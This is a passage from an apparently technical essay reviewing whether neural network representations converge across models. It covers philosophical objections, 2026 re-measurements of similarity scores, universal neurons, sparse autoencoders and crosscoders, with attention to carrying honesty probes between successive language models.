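where K is the kernel. Every distance is then the same in both models, and a rotation or reflection plus a shift carries one set of vectors onto the other. This is an affine map of the most restricted kind. In such a world, a developer could move any linear probe from one model to the other without loss.

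The experiments don't test this prediction. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that the nearest-neighbour score leaves distances unconstrained, whereas the idealised analysis implies that distances agree. Models could therefore score well and still be far from the derived result. The language models in the caption experiment also learned by predicting the next token rather than by contrasting pairs, although Huh and colleagues cite related arguments for predictive training. *An Empirically Grounded Identifiability Theory Will Accelerate Self Supervised Learning Research* uses identifiability theory, which studies when data determine a representation, to argue that such convergence can arise in self-supervised learning, but concedes that the theory can't yet explain why self-supervised learning works so well in practice.

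Huh and colleagues used colour as one check on real data. They counted how often pixel colours appear within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and built a three-dimensional layout of colours from the resulting PMI table. They built other layouts from the vectors that two language models produced for sentences such as "This color is red". All the layouts roughly resembled a standard map of how people perceive colours. However, colour is a favourable case, because colour names correspond fairly well to what a camera records.

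Other cases are less favourable. Imagine the history of a piece of software in which half of all events are sound releases, a quarter are releases with a hidden flaw, and a quarter are crashes. Let a nearby pair be a flawed release and a crash, in that order, with probability 1/8, and a sound release and a crash with probability 1/16. With logarithms to base 2, the PMI values are:

- flawed release and crash: log₂ [ 1/8 ÷ (1/4 × 1/4) ] = 1
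- sound release and crash: log₂ [ 1/16 ÷ (1/2 × 1/4) ] = −1

A model that observes every event in full will place crashes nearer to flawed releases than to sound ones, other things being equal. Suppose a second model is trained on a log that describes both kinds of release as "tests passed". The two probabilities then merge into 3/16, which is also what chance would give (3/4 × 1/4), so the PMI is exactly 0 and the log shows no association between releases and crashes. The second model also has the same vector for both kinds of release, so no map could recover from it which releases were flawed.

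Real training data are far richer than this log. But people are least likely to have written down the facts a developer most wants honest reports about, such as flaws nobody noticed.

### What the authors concede

Huh and colleagues discuss possible exceptions to the one-to-one assumption. Language may not capture the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and no image obviously conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which two models align only up to a limit that depends on the information their inputs share and on each model's capacity. As a preliminary test, they had a language model summarise long picture descriptions at different lengths. Longer captions agreed better with the pictures, as the weaker version predicts.

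"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also mentions that models may be growing alike partly because their makers make similar choices. AI researchers tend to want systems that reason like people, and they choose designs that run well on the available hardware. Robotics hasn't shown the same level of convergence, and a system that only has to predict how proteins fold or keep a car in its lane may do better with a shortcut that has little to do with reality in general.

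Huh and colleagues suggest that if models approach an accurate picture of the world as they grow, hallucination, the tendency to output false statements, may decrease. They add that this depends on future training data recording the world in enough detail and variety.

Even if larger models hallucinate less, as predicted, they could become more accurate without becoming more honest. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also predicts that larger models will reflect the biases in their data more accurately instead of exaggerating them. By the same reasoning, they might faithfully reproduce a common misconception in their training text.

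### Convergence on reality, or on us

Philosophers and philosophically minded researchers have mostly accepted that models share structure but objected to the word "reality". In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) argue that Huh and colleagues conflate several claims: that representations share a structure, that they share more of it over time, that the structure is accurate, that its accuracy is improving, and that it captures the fundamental nature of the world. Ramidi and Scharp defend only the first claim, reject the last, and leave the rest open.

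Their best example is the dragon. The English and Portuguese words for "dragon" have nearly the same neighbours, including the words for serpents and monsters, and pictures of dragons lie close to pictures of serpents. So the shared structure includes dragons, which don't exist. Other words, such as "hot" and "cold", describe people's reactions more than the world. The same lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has been in hot water and hot to a hand that has been in cold water.

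They also borrow an argument from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An object is "grue" if it is green and observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before then. "Grue" seems artificial, but a language that started from "grue" and "bleen", which swaps the two colors, would need an equally awkward definition of "green". Our own categories might be just as contrived relative to whatever is fundamental. If every model inherits our categories, agreement between models can't rule this out.

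*Reality and Practice* similarly argues that the Platonic interpretation goes beyond the mathematics, because the formalism only compares relations between items and the derivation ends at a co-occurrence statistic. On its alternative reading, which draws on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, models converge on how people use words and images, and that use changes over time.

Margot Stakenborg's *An Ontology of Representations* gives the most practical version of the objection. It argues that vision models are trained on what people chose to photograph, language models are trained on what people chose to write, and both types of network have similar biases, which would be enough to explain the convergence. Defenders can reply that the hypothesis concerns the limit, in which a model learns from satellite images, medical scans, protein structures and everything else. Stakenborg takes this reply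 seriously, but answers that all of this data would still come from human instruments used for human purposes. She also doubts that data from every scale would combine into one picture, since physicists use different theories at different scales, and the limits that connect those theories are often not smooth.

The best reply is probably to drop the claim about a Platonic reality and keep the claim about statistics. Huh and colleagues allow that an "event" may be no more than an index for observations, with no further physical meaning. The critics Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, also describe a modest reading on which models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data. Dragons are no problem for this version, because people write about them and draw them, usually with scales and wings, and the regularities in those texts and drawings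 are real.

Ramidi and Scharp complete the reply with their own explanation of the shared structure. When things occur together in the world, people experience them together, and so write about and photograph them together. On this account, the agreement between models is neither a coincidence nor purely an artefact of training. Isola, the 2024 paper's senior author, gave Quanta Magazine a similar explanation, saying that language and vision models align "because they're both shadows of the same world".

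Models are mostly tested on more data of human origin, so their success supports the claim that they have captured the world as people record it, but doesn't obviously support anything stronger. This matters for a realist who may want to use the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science, which *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets out step by step. The argument is that scientific theories are probably close to the truth, because their accurate new predictions would be miraculous if they were far from it.

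According to *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a realist should expect convergence everywhere and treat any deviation as incomplete learning, while a pragmatist, who thinks that models represent whatever their tasks demand, should expect partial convergence and several equally good solutions. For a developer, the difference matters most when training changes. Stakenborg points out that if models resemble each other because they learn from human data, the resemblance depends on how companies currently train them. A successor that learned mainly from simulations, or from its own experiments, might not resemble them.

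### What a shared representation means

Even if the modest reading is right and two models share a great deal of structure, it remains unclear what any particular part of that structure stands for. Landau and Keren base this objection on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose an animal has an internal state that dogs normally cause, but that a horse in bad light sometimes causes too. The state could represent dogs and occasionally be mistaken, or it could represent "dog, or horse in bad light" and never be mistaken. Correlations alone don't favour either description, because the state is correlated with horses in bad light as well as with dogs.

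The same puzzle arises for truth. A direction in a model's representation might separate true statements from false ones, and also separate statements that most writers would endorse from those they would reject, since the two distinctions agree on nearly all easy sentences. A second model could have a matching direction, with the same neighbours around every sentence, whichever distinction the direction represents. Measuring similarity more accurately wouldn't help determine which one it is, since both models might have the direction for popular opinion.

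Landau and Keren recommend looking at what the rest of the system does with a state. They draw on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that a state can acquire content through learning, as it comes to play a reliable part in successful behaviour. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) similarly argues that a match between a model's internal structure and the world isn't enough to give the model's states content about the world, but may contribute if it plays the right role in what the model does.

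This is a good reply to the objection, but it means the evidence has to come from a different kind of experiment. A researcher would have to change the model's state while it is running and see which answers change, especially on questions where the truth is unpopular. The result for one model may not hold for the next, because the old model might use the shared direction to decide what to assert while its successor uses it only to predict what a typical writer would say.

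## How the hypothesis fared when measured again in 2026

In 2024, the evidence for convergence between language and vision was a score of 0.16 and a tendency for the score to rise as language models improved. Three research groups re-examined both in 2026. All three started from the same 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions, but each reached a different conclusion about what the models have in common.

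The disputes of 2026 are largely about what the scores used to compare image and text representations can detect. Researchers compare language models with the same scores, so the disputes also matter to a developer replacing one language model with another, even though that developer doesn't need image and text representations to match.

### Two scores for the whole pattern

The mutual nearest-neighbour score looks only at the few items closest to each item. CKA and RSA use every pair.

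For CKA, write each model's vectors as a table with one row per item and subtract each column's average. Call the two tables X and Y. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1. It is high when the pairs of items with large inner products in one model also have large inner products in the other. Rotating a model's vectors, or rescaling them all by the same factor, doesn't change it.

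Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. For each model, it ranks the distances between all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of items from shortest to longest. It then computes the correlation between the two sets of ranks, so only the order of the distances affects the result.

Two models can score below 1 on both CKA and RSA even when their representations translate perfectly. Suppose a model represents four items as the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and its successor uses the same vectors with the second number multiplied by ten. CKA is then 0.71 and RSA 0.87, although an affine map recovers the original vectors exactly.

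### Similarity that comes from size

With only two items, CKA is always 1, provided each model gives them different vectors. Subtracting the average leaves each model with one vector and its exact opposite, so any two models have the same pattern, even if they are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues show that a milder form of this problem affects realistic comparisons. It depends on the width d (the number of entries in each vector) relative to the number of items n. In a very wide space, random vectors are all almost equally far apart, and two models whose vectors are all equally far apart look alike.

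This gives CKA a chance level of order d/n. For two models of the same width that produce pure noise, a short calculation gives about d/(n + d). With 1,024 items and vectors of 4,096 numbers, typical of a mid-sized language model, two such models would score 0.8. The chance level of the mutual nearest-neighbour score is k/(n − 1), regardless of width. Larger language models usually have wider vectors, so their raw CKA with a vision model would tend to rise even if nothing else changed.

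The bias also affects models that really are similar. Gröger and colleagues prove that if the true CKA of two models is, say, 0.25, the measured value approaches 1 as the vectors get wider while the number of items stays the same. RSA is largely free of this bias. In their simulations with noise, RSA scores stayed near zero at every width.

Depth inflates the scores in another way, because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, as Huh and colleagues did. Two networks with 12 and 32 layers give 384 chances of a high score by luck, while networks with 40 and 80 layers give 3,200. The expected inflation grows slowly, at most with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, but it is always greater for deeper models.

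The remedy is to find out what the same procedure would report if there were nothing to find. Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each picture is paired with a random one, recompute the score for every pair of layers, and take the best again. After a few hundred shuffles they have a threshold t that chance exceeds only 5 per cent of the time. The calibrated score is

(s − t) / (1 − t),

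or zero if the raw score s is below the threshold. Perfect agreement still scores 1. Suppose two wide models have a raw CKA of 0.70 and a threshold of 0.60, while two narrow ones have 0.50 and 0.30. The wide pair looks more similar until calibration, which gives it 0.25 against 0.29 for the narrow pair.

They applied this to 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model from the 2024 study. For each score, they computed its correlation with the capability of the language model:

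| Score | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trends in the global scores shrink considerably, although 0.45 is still well above zero. The neighbour scores hardly change. All 204 pairs remain more similar than chance on the global scores, so language and vision models do share some large-scale structure, but there is little sign that they share more of it as they improve.

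Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which inputs they place near each other. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since each input would necessarily have the same neighbours in two models with the same overall geometry.

### From a thousand items to fifteen million

The surviving claim depends on what counts as a near neighbour. With 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1 per cent. If a dozen of the pictures show football matches, two models can agree on most of a football picture's neighbours merely by recognising football. In a collection of 15 million with the same proportion of football pictures, there would be about 176,000 of them, and the models would have to agree on which ten are closest.

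Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, including Alexei Efros, whose doubts about the original captions came up earlier, ran this harder test in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026). They kept the 1,024 original items as queries and searched for neighbours in increasingly large collections, up to a million items from Wikipedia and 15 million from the web. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one. A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level for such a large collection, but most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the team's filter had missed.

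When k grew with the collection, so that it was always 1 per cent of the items, the score stayed the same. At 15 million items, this means counting the nearest 150,000 as neighbours. The models group items into similar rough categories at any scale, but they differ on which of many similar items is most similar. The paper illustrates this with two reasonable choices of nearest neighbour for a photograph of a car. The vision model's is another car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car in any pose.

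This is a serious problem for the Aristotelian version. Koepke and colleagues argue that ten neighbours out of a thousand were never "local" in any strict sense, so the agreement that survived calibration is coarse. They argue that the local agreement Gröger and colleagues kept and the global agreement Gröger and colleagues discarded both reflect the same overlap in broad categories. Their criticism of the word "local" seems right, but it doesn't explain why local agreement tracks capability after calibration while global agreement mostly doesn't.

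Most other explanations for the drop fail. Two language models reading the same captions kept most of their agreement, as did two vision models, so the score doesn't generally fail in large collections. Different choices of layers and models produced the same drop. Short captions explain at most part of the drop. When the team had Google's Gemini 3 Flash describe the million Wikipedia images again, in 478 words on average, the scores were higher throughout but still fell.

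The comparison with same-modality pairs isn't quite fair, though, because two language models get the same text, whereas a vision model and a language model get different records of one scene. A description leaves things out even at 478 words, and in a dense collection those omissions may decide which item ranks nearest. Koepke and colleagues also found that the neighbour score can fall for reasons unrelated to the models' geometry. When they gave each caption twelve pictures instead of one, the score dropped from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA and RSA barely changed. The vision model's list of neighbours had filled with pictures that shared a caption, and the language model's list could not match it.

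They therefore also used CKA and RSA on ImageNet photographs, which are sorted into a thousand classes. Agreement between language and vision rose with the length of the descriptions up to 100 to 250 words, then levelled off. It reached 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement between two vision models when measured with CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent with RSA. The two measures differ because CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the vectors vary most. In the pair of models that the team examined most closely, three directions carried 80 per cent of CKA's weight. RSA was 0.75 for those three directions alone and 0.55 for all directions together. Two models can therefore have a high CKA score even if they disagree about almost all finer distinctions.

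### Whether better models still agree more

Low agreement today would matter less if it were rising steadily. Koepke and colleagues took the 19 language models from the 2024 study and fitted straight lines relating their performance on various tests to their alignment with DINOv2. They then checked whether 36 newer models continued these trends.

On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the lines did not predict how well the newer models aligned with vision. Their R² values were between −0.58 and −1.75, which is worse than guessing the average (an R² of 0) and far from a perfect prediction (an R² of 1). The newer models did better on the tests but were no better aligned with vision. On two tests closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued, with R² of 0.30 and 0.49, but it disappeared there too when the team used calibrated CKA or RSA.

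This is decent evidence that the trend has flattened, but it has three limitations. The lines for mathematics and general knowledge were a loose fit even to the original 19 models. The newer models were open models of up to 70 billion parameters, mostly from 2024 and 2025, so the strongest models of 2026 are untested. The experiment also kept the same vision models, so it could not have detected further convergence that only a better vision model would reveal, although the result was the same for four sizes of DINOv2.

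Gröger and colleagues' comparison of trends before and after calibration leaves out RSA, a global score that uses the order of distances but not their size. Among the original 19 models, Koepke and colleagues found that performance on the two text-prediction tests accounted for 60 and 69 per cent of the variation in calibrated RSA. This complicates Gröger and colleagues' account, because it shows that at least one global trend survived calibration.

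Phillip Isola, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, discussed the disagreements with Koepke and colleagues, who thank him in their acknowledgements. The 2024 paper already contained part of a reply, in a weaker version of the hypothesis that limits alignment to the information shared by two models' inputs. The new results fit that version reasonably well, but they are harder to reconcile with the paper's argument for preferring nearest neighbours to CKA. It now seems that language and vision models agree fairly well on broad differences, such as that between an orange and Bill Gates, but not on finer ones, such as that between two similar oranges.

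### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

The third study, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026), offers an explanation for the odd behaviour of the global scores. It points out that earlier comparisons changed two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores distances once it has picked the neighbours, whereas CKA is global and depends on numerical values. Either difference could explain why one trend survives and the other doesn't.

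To separate them, they built a global score that ignores distances, using minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree links all n items so that there is a path between any two, using the least total length of link. It always has n − 1 links. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

When each item is a single number, the shortest tree simply joins each point to the next. For the five words from the earlier example, the links are:

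- Model A: dog–wolf, wolf–cat, cat–receipt, receipt–invoice
- Model B: cat–dog, dog–wolf, wolf–invoice, invoice–receipt

The trees share two links out of four, so the score is 0.5. The score expected by chance is 2/n, which is 0.4 for five words but only 0.002 for 1,024 items.

Across the same 204 pairs of models, the calibrated tree score rose with capability much as the neighbour score did. The two scores ranked the pairs almost identically, with a correlation of 0.968. You et al. conclude that models converge, at both the local and the global scale, on which items are related.

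Calling the tree "global" is generous, however, because a minimum spanning tree always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. In the example, both shared links are of this kind, and the only link that joins the animals to the paperwork differs between the models. A high correlation between the tree score and the neighbour score therefore partly results from this overlap. The study also used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, so the objection about coarseness applies to it in full. If the models' nearest neighbours don't match among 15 million items, their trees would probably differ as well.

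The more useful half of the study adds distances back in. You and colleagues first rescale each model's distances to a common unit. They then give every shared link a weight of

exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ),

where D₁ and D₂ are its lengths in the two models and τ sets the tolerance. A link with the same length in both models counts fully, and a small τ punishes even slight differences. This table gives the share of the original agreement that remained, along with the weight of a link whose two lengths differ by 10 per cent:

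| τ | Weight at a 10% difference | Neighbour agreement left | Tree agreement left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The very poor result in the last row comes from an extreme test, in which a difference of 1 per cent already reduces a link's weight by nearly two thirds. The first row suggests that shared links typically differ in length by about a fifth, which a developer could probably tolerate.

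You and colleagues accept that a stricter test must lower the score, but they put more weight on the finding that the score's rise with capability also flattens as the test gets stricter, at both scales. The rise also flattened when they measured distance in a way that adapts to the local spread of the data, and when they tested videos and text. Some flattening might be expected anyway when scores are this low, but the general pattern fits the other evidence. After calibration, scores that keep only an order or a list of neighbours, including RSA, preserved the trend with capability among the 2024 models, while scores that depend on exact values mostly lost it.

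When distances differ between two models, it may or may not be possible to translate one model's concepts into the other's, because an affine map can undo some distortions, such as the stretching of the square, but not others.

### Pairs of language models

Agreement within one modality is of a different order. Koepke and colleagues measured how often two models pick the same single nearest neighbour:

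| Pair | Collection | Same nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B and OpenLLaMA 13B | up to 1 million captions | 0.59–0.62 |
| DINOv2 base and DINOv2 giant | up to 1 million pictures | 0.35–0.45 |
| DINOv2 base and OpenLLaMA 3B | 1,024 items | 0.058 |
| DINOv2 base and OpenLLaMA 3B | 15 million items | 0.001 |

The two OpenLLaMA models, a good stand-in for a model and its larger version, pick the same caption out of a million about six times in ten. That is impressive, but they still differ about four times in ten despite belonging to one family.

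The best figures for language models from different families, which are closer to the case of a new training run, come from the ImageNet experiment. Koepke and colleagues computed RSA separately within each class, so models couldn't score well just by separating dogs from teapots. The scores measured how closely the models agreed on which images within a class were most similar to each other. Across six language models, they ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. The agreement hardly changed as the team added smaller directions, so it didn't depend on a few dominant ones. This result alone would suggest that translation between successive language models is easy.

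But the language models read only descriptions of the images, which Gemini had written under instructions to be "factual and visual", covering objects, colours, textures and lighting. So the figures show that language models organise long visual descriptions in much the same way when one author has written them all in one style. The experimenters also averaged each model's vectors over all the tokens of a description, so two descriptions that share many words would tend to end up close together in any competent model, and quite possibly in one that only counts words. Calibration doesn't remove this effect, because shuffling the descriptions breaks the match in wording as well as in meaning.

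Agreement was lower when the text contained less information. On the short original Wikipedia captions, the score for one pair of language models from different families dropped to 0.75, compared with 0.92 or more for language models reading Gemini's descriptions of the same pictures. Koepke and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the captions. Another possibility is that a short caption leaves more for the model to fill in from its own knowledge, and that models differ more in what they fill in than in how they process the text itself. That would make honest reports harder to translate, because the text seldom indicates whether a claim is true.

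The truth of the descriptions could not have affected the ImageNet scores, because the language models could not check them against the photographs. A model given "a brown dog lies on a red sofa" cannot tell whether the photograph contains a brown dog. The set also has no matched false descriptions.

These scores would not be a good test even with sentences that a model can check. Here are two toy models and four sentences about capital cities. The first number stands for the city and the second for the country. Model A has a third number, which is positive when the sentence is true.

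| Sentence | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (3, 2, 0.5) | (3, 2) |
| Paris is in Peru | (3, −2, −0.5) | (3, −2) |
| Lima is in Peru | (−3, −2, 0.5) | (−3, −2) |
| Lima is in France | (−3, 2, −0.5) | (−3, 2) |

Every sentence has the same nearest neighbours in both models, so the neighbour score is 1. The distances have the same order, so RSA is also 1, and CKA is 0.9997. A linear probe on model A can tell true sentences from false ones without error by using the third number, but no linear probe can do this on model B, because the two true sentences lie at opposite corners of a rectangle and the two false ones at the other two. For the same reason, no affine map from B to A can reconstruct the third number.

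A developer comparing an old model with a new one could get near-perfect similarity scores in this situation, because the missing number accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in model A. To find out whether the new model has the concept, the developer has to look for it specifically.

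## Looking for the same features in different language models

To look for the same concept in two models, researchers first need to choose which units to compare. The earliest comparisons matched individual neurons, each of which is a single entry in a layer's vector of activity. Few neurons matched between language models, so researchers now mostly use a separate learned tool to extract features and match those instead. The tool introduces its own errors and arbitrary choices, which makes it hard to tell whether two models differ or only their extracted features do.

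### From neurons to features

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks similar to AlexNet on ImageNet, starting from different random weights. They matched each neuron in one network with the neuron in the same layer of another network whose activity correlated most with it. In the first layer, 17 per cent of neurons had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. This share rose to 37, 63 and 92 per cent over the next three layers, then fell to 75 per cent in the fifth.

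Li and colleagues matched neurons more successfully in the early layers when they predicted each neuron from a weighted sum of several neurons in the other network. On average, about five neurons were enough in the first layer and two or three in the second. The researchers concluded that networks learn the same small subspaces but represent them with different axes. In the deeper layers, the predictions were poor even when every neuron could contribute, which the researchers could not fully explain.

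The 2020 article *Zoom In* claimed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", where a circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. If this universality claim were true, researchers could explain a feature once and then recognise it in every new model.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested the claim on neurons under deliberately favourable conditions. Their five GPT-2 models had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights. They ran the models on 100 million tokens and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the others. They then took each neuron's best correlation with each other model and subtracted a baseline, computed by randomly mixing the neurons within a layer. They counted a neuron as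 universal if the difference, averaged over the other four models, was above 0.5.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 (1.3 per cent) passed, compared with 4.2 per cent in the small GPT-2. Universal neurons usually had a clear meaning. One was active almost exactly when the previous token contained a comma, and another was active in medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such neurons through training and found that over 80 per cent remained universal at later checkpoints. Switching them off made the model's predictions significantly worse.

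These figures rule out translating a language model neuron by neuron, but two models may still share more than 1 per cent of their concepts. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. Two networks could have the same features but spread them differently.

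### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It takes a representation x and produces an approximation x̂ in two steps, which together give

x̂ = W′σ(Wx + b).

The encoder computes h = σ(Wx + b), where σ typically replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector h has one entry for each feature. It usually has many more entries than x, and nearly all of its entries are zero for any given input. The decoder multiplies each nonzero entry by that feature's direction, a column of W′, and adds up the results.

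Training makes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small while keeping h sparse. Some autoencoders keep h sparse with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the total size of the active entries. Others use a TopK rule that keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The autoencoder learns its features without labels. Afterwards, a person or another language model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and describes the feature.

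Suppose a representation has two numbers but the model tracks three properties of a text: French along (1, 0), legal language along (0, 1), and verse along (−1, −1). An encoder whose rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−½, −½), with b = 0, gives these results:

| Text | Representation | French, legal, verse | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| French letter | (3, 0) | 3, 0, 0 | (3, 0) |
| French contract | (3, 2) | 3, 2, 0 | (3, 2) |
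| English poem | (−4, −4) | 0, 0, 4 | (−4, −4) |
| French poem | (1, −2) | 1, 0, 0.5 | (0.5, −0.5) |

The first three reconstructions are exact. The French poem contains 3 units of French and 2 of verse, but the two directions partly cancel, so the encoder underestimates both. Sparsity matters because three features fit into two dimensions only if features that interfere are seldom active together.

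### Matching the dictionaries of two models

Once each model has its own dictionary of features, a researcher can ask which entries correspond. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, did this in four steps:

1. Run both models on the same text and record how active every feature is on every token.
2. Pair each feature in one dictionary with the feature in the other whose activity correlates most with it.
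3. Discard doubtful pairs. They removed features that were most active on punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, pairs whose top five tokens had no keyword in common, and cases where several features had the same partner.
4. Put the decoder directions of the paired features into two tables, row by row, and measure how similar the tables are.

This procedure compares how two models arrange features, rather than inputs as the earlier similarity scores did. One of its scores is RSA, applied to distances between features. The other, singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), keeps the main directions in each table, finds the weighted sums of them that correlate most between the two tables, and averages those correlations. Unlike RSA, SVCCA allows one table to be a stretched version of the other, so it better indicates whether an affine map would fit.

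Middle layers matched best. Between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired features. RSA was only 0.195, against a random baseline of 0.0004. The features in the two models are clearly related, but they aren't spaced in the same way.

Lan and colleagues also compared groups of features for particular topics, which they found through keywords such as "rage" for emotions. These are the SVCCA scores for two pairs of models, with the average for shuffled pairs in brackets:

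| Topic | Pythia 70M and 160M | Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.46 (0.06) |
| Calendar | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Countries | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.39 (0.17) |
| Emotions | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.12) |

All of these differ significantly from chance except countries in the Gemma pair, where shuffling did at least as well in about 7 per cent of trials.

The scores describe a minority of features, because only 10 to 30 per cent of pairs passed the filters. In a comparison of Llama 3 8B Instruct with Llama 3.1 8B, 7 per cent passed, with an SVCCA of 0.3. The random baseline shows that the pairing matters among the remaining pairs, but it doesn't cover the features that Lan and colleagues discarded. For the Pythia models, they used only 30,000 tokens to match dictionaries of 32,768 features, so the correlation for a rare feature could depend on a handful of words,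 although they report that other amounts of text didn't change the results drastically.

The keyword filter is a particular problem for honest reports. A feature for calendar dates has characteristic tokens, such as the names of months, but a feature for whether a statement is true would be active on "France" in one sentence and "Peru" in another. The filter could therefore discard the pair even if both models had the feature. The method also requires both models to split text into tokens the same way, which successive models often don't.

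### Two dictionaries for one model

A comparison like this changes both the language model and the autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the language model fixed. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, with the same text in the same order, and varied only the random seed.

Both dictionaries described the same vectors, so Paulo and Belrose could compare their directions directly. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. An algorithm found the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

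By this standard the two dictionaries shared 42 per cent of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with a larger dictionary of 131,000 features, the share was 30 per cent. Training more autoencoders revealed further matches only slowly. With nine autoencoders trained on Pythia from different seeds, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's features still appeared in none of the other eight.

Only some of the unshared features were meaningless. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would be active. The feature's partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to fragments of words, often in foreign languages.

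The overlap between dictionaries depends on how the autoencoders are set up and trained. Longer training increased it, and larger dictionaries reduced it. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more stable than the newer TopK kind. Earlier studies, which used smaller dictionaries and an L1 penalty, had found that runs on GPT-2 shared over 90 per cent of their features.

Because the dictionaries came from the same model, a perfect method would have found complete agreement. If the dictionaries of an old model and its successor share 30 per cent of their features, the mismatch may therefore reflect differences between the autoencoders more than between the models. The same problem undermines one hope behind this research, which was to list all of a model's features and so verify, for example, that it will never lie. Even if one dictionary contains no feature for deception, an autoencoder trained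 with a different seed might find one.

Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the representation, not a list of the features the model "truly" uses. One dictionary may have a single feature for dogs where another has separate features for terriers and hounds. Both can describe the model well, and in either one a probe's direction may be a sum of several features. A developer can therefore use a dictionary to translate a concept, but shouldn't assume that the concept will have its own feature.

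Sharing a random seed can also make two autoencoders' features agree. Google DeepMind used one seed for every autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection, and Paulo and Belrose think that another group's success in matching features between neighbouring layers probably depended on this. Lan and colleagues also took their Gemma 2 autoencoders from this collection, but the shared seed should matter less in their study because the models they compared have different coordinates and vectors of different lengths.

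### How a penalty can make a feature look exclusive

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning one dictionary for both models. Researchers introduced it in 2024 to study fine-tuning, the further training that turns a base model into, for instance, a chat assistant. As Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe it, each feature j has one activation fⱼ(x) but two directions, one in each model:

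- base model: Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ(base) + b(base)
- chat model: Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ(chat) + b(chat)

These sums should reproduce the two models' representations of the text x. If a feature's base direction has length zero, the feature contributes nothing to the base model's sum and looks exclusive to the chat model. With ‖·‖ for length, the usual measure is

Δ = ½ [1 + (‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / max(‖d(chat)‖, ‖d(base)‖)].

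The score is 1 for a feature that only the chat model seems to have, 0 for one that only the base model seems to have, and 0.5 for one that is equally strong in both. Minder and colleagues label features above 0.9 "chat-only" and those from 0.4 to 0.6 "shared".

The original crosscoder has an L1 penalty, λ Σⱼ fⱼ(x)(‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖), where λ sets the weight given to sparsity. This penalty can produce a value of 1 for a concept that both models have.

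A concept might have strength 1 in the base model and 2 in the chat model. With a penalty weight λ of 2 and a feature activation of 1, training sets the base length d to 0, which minimises (1 − d)² + 2d, and the chat length to 1, which minimises (2 − d)² + 2d. Then Δ = 1, and the concept looks new in the chat model even though the base model also has it. Minder and colleagues call this error complete shrinkage. Without the penalty, the lengths would be 1 and 2, and Δ would be 0.75.

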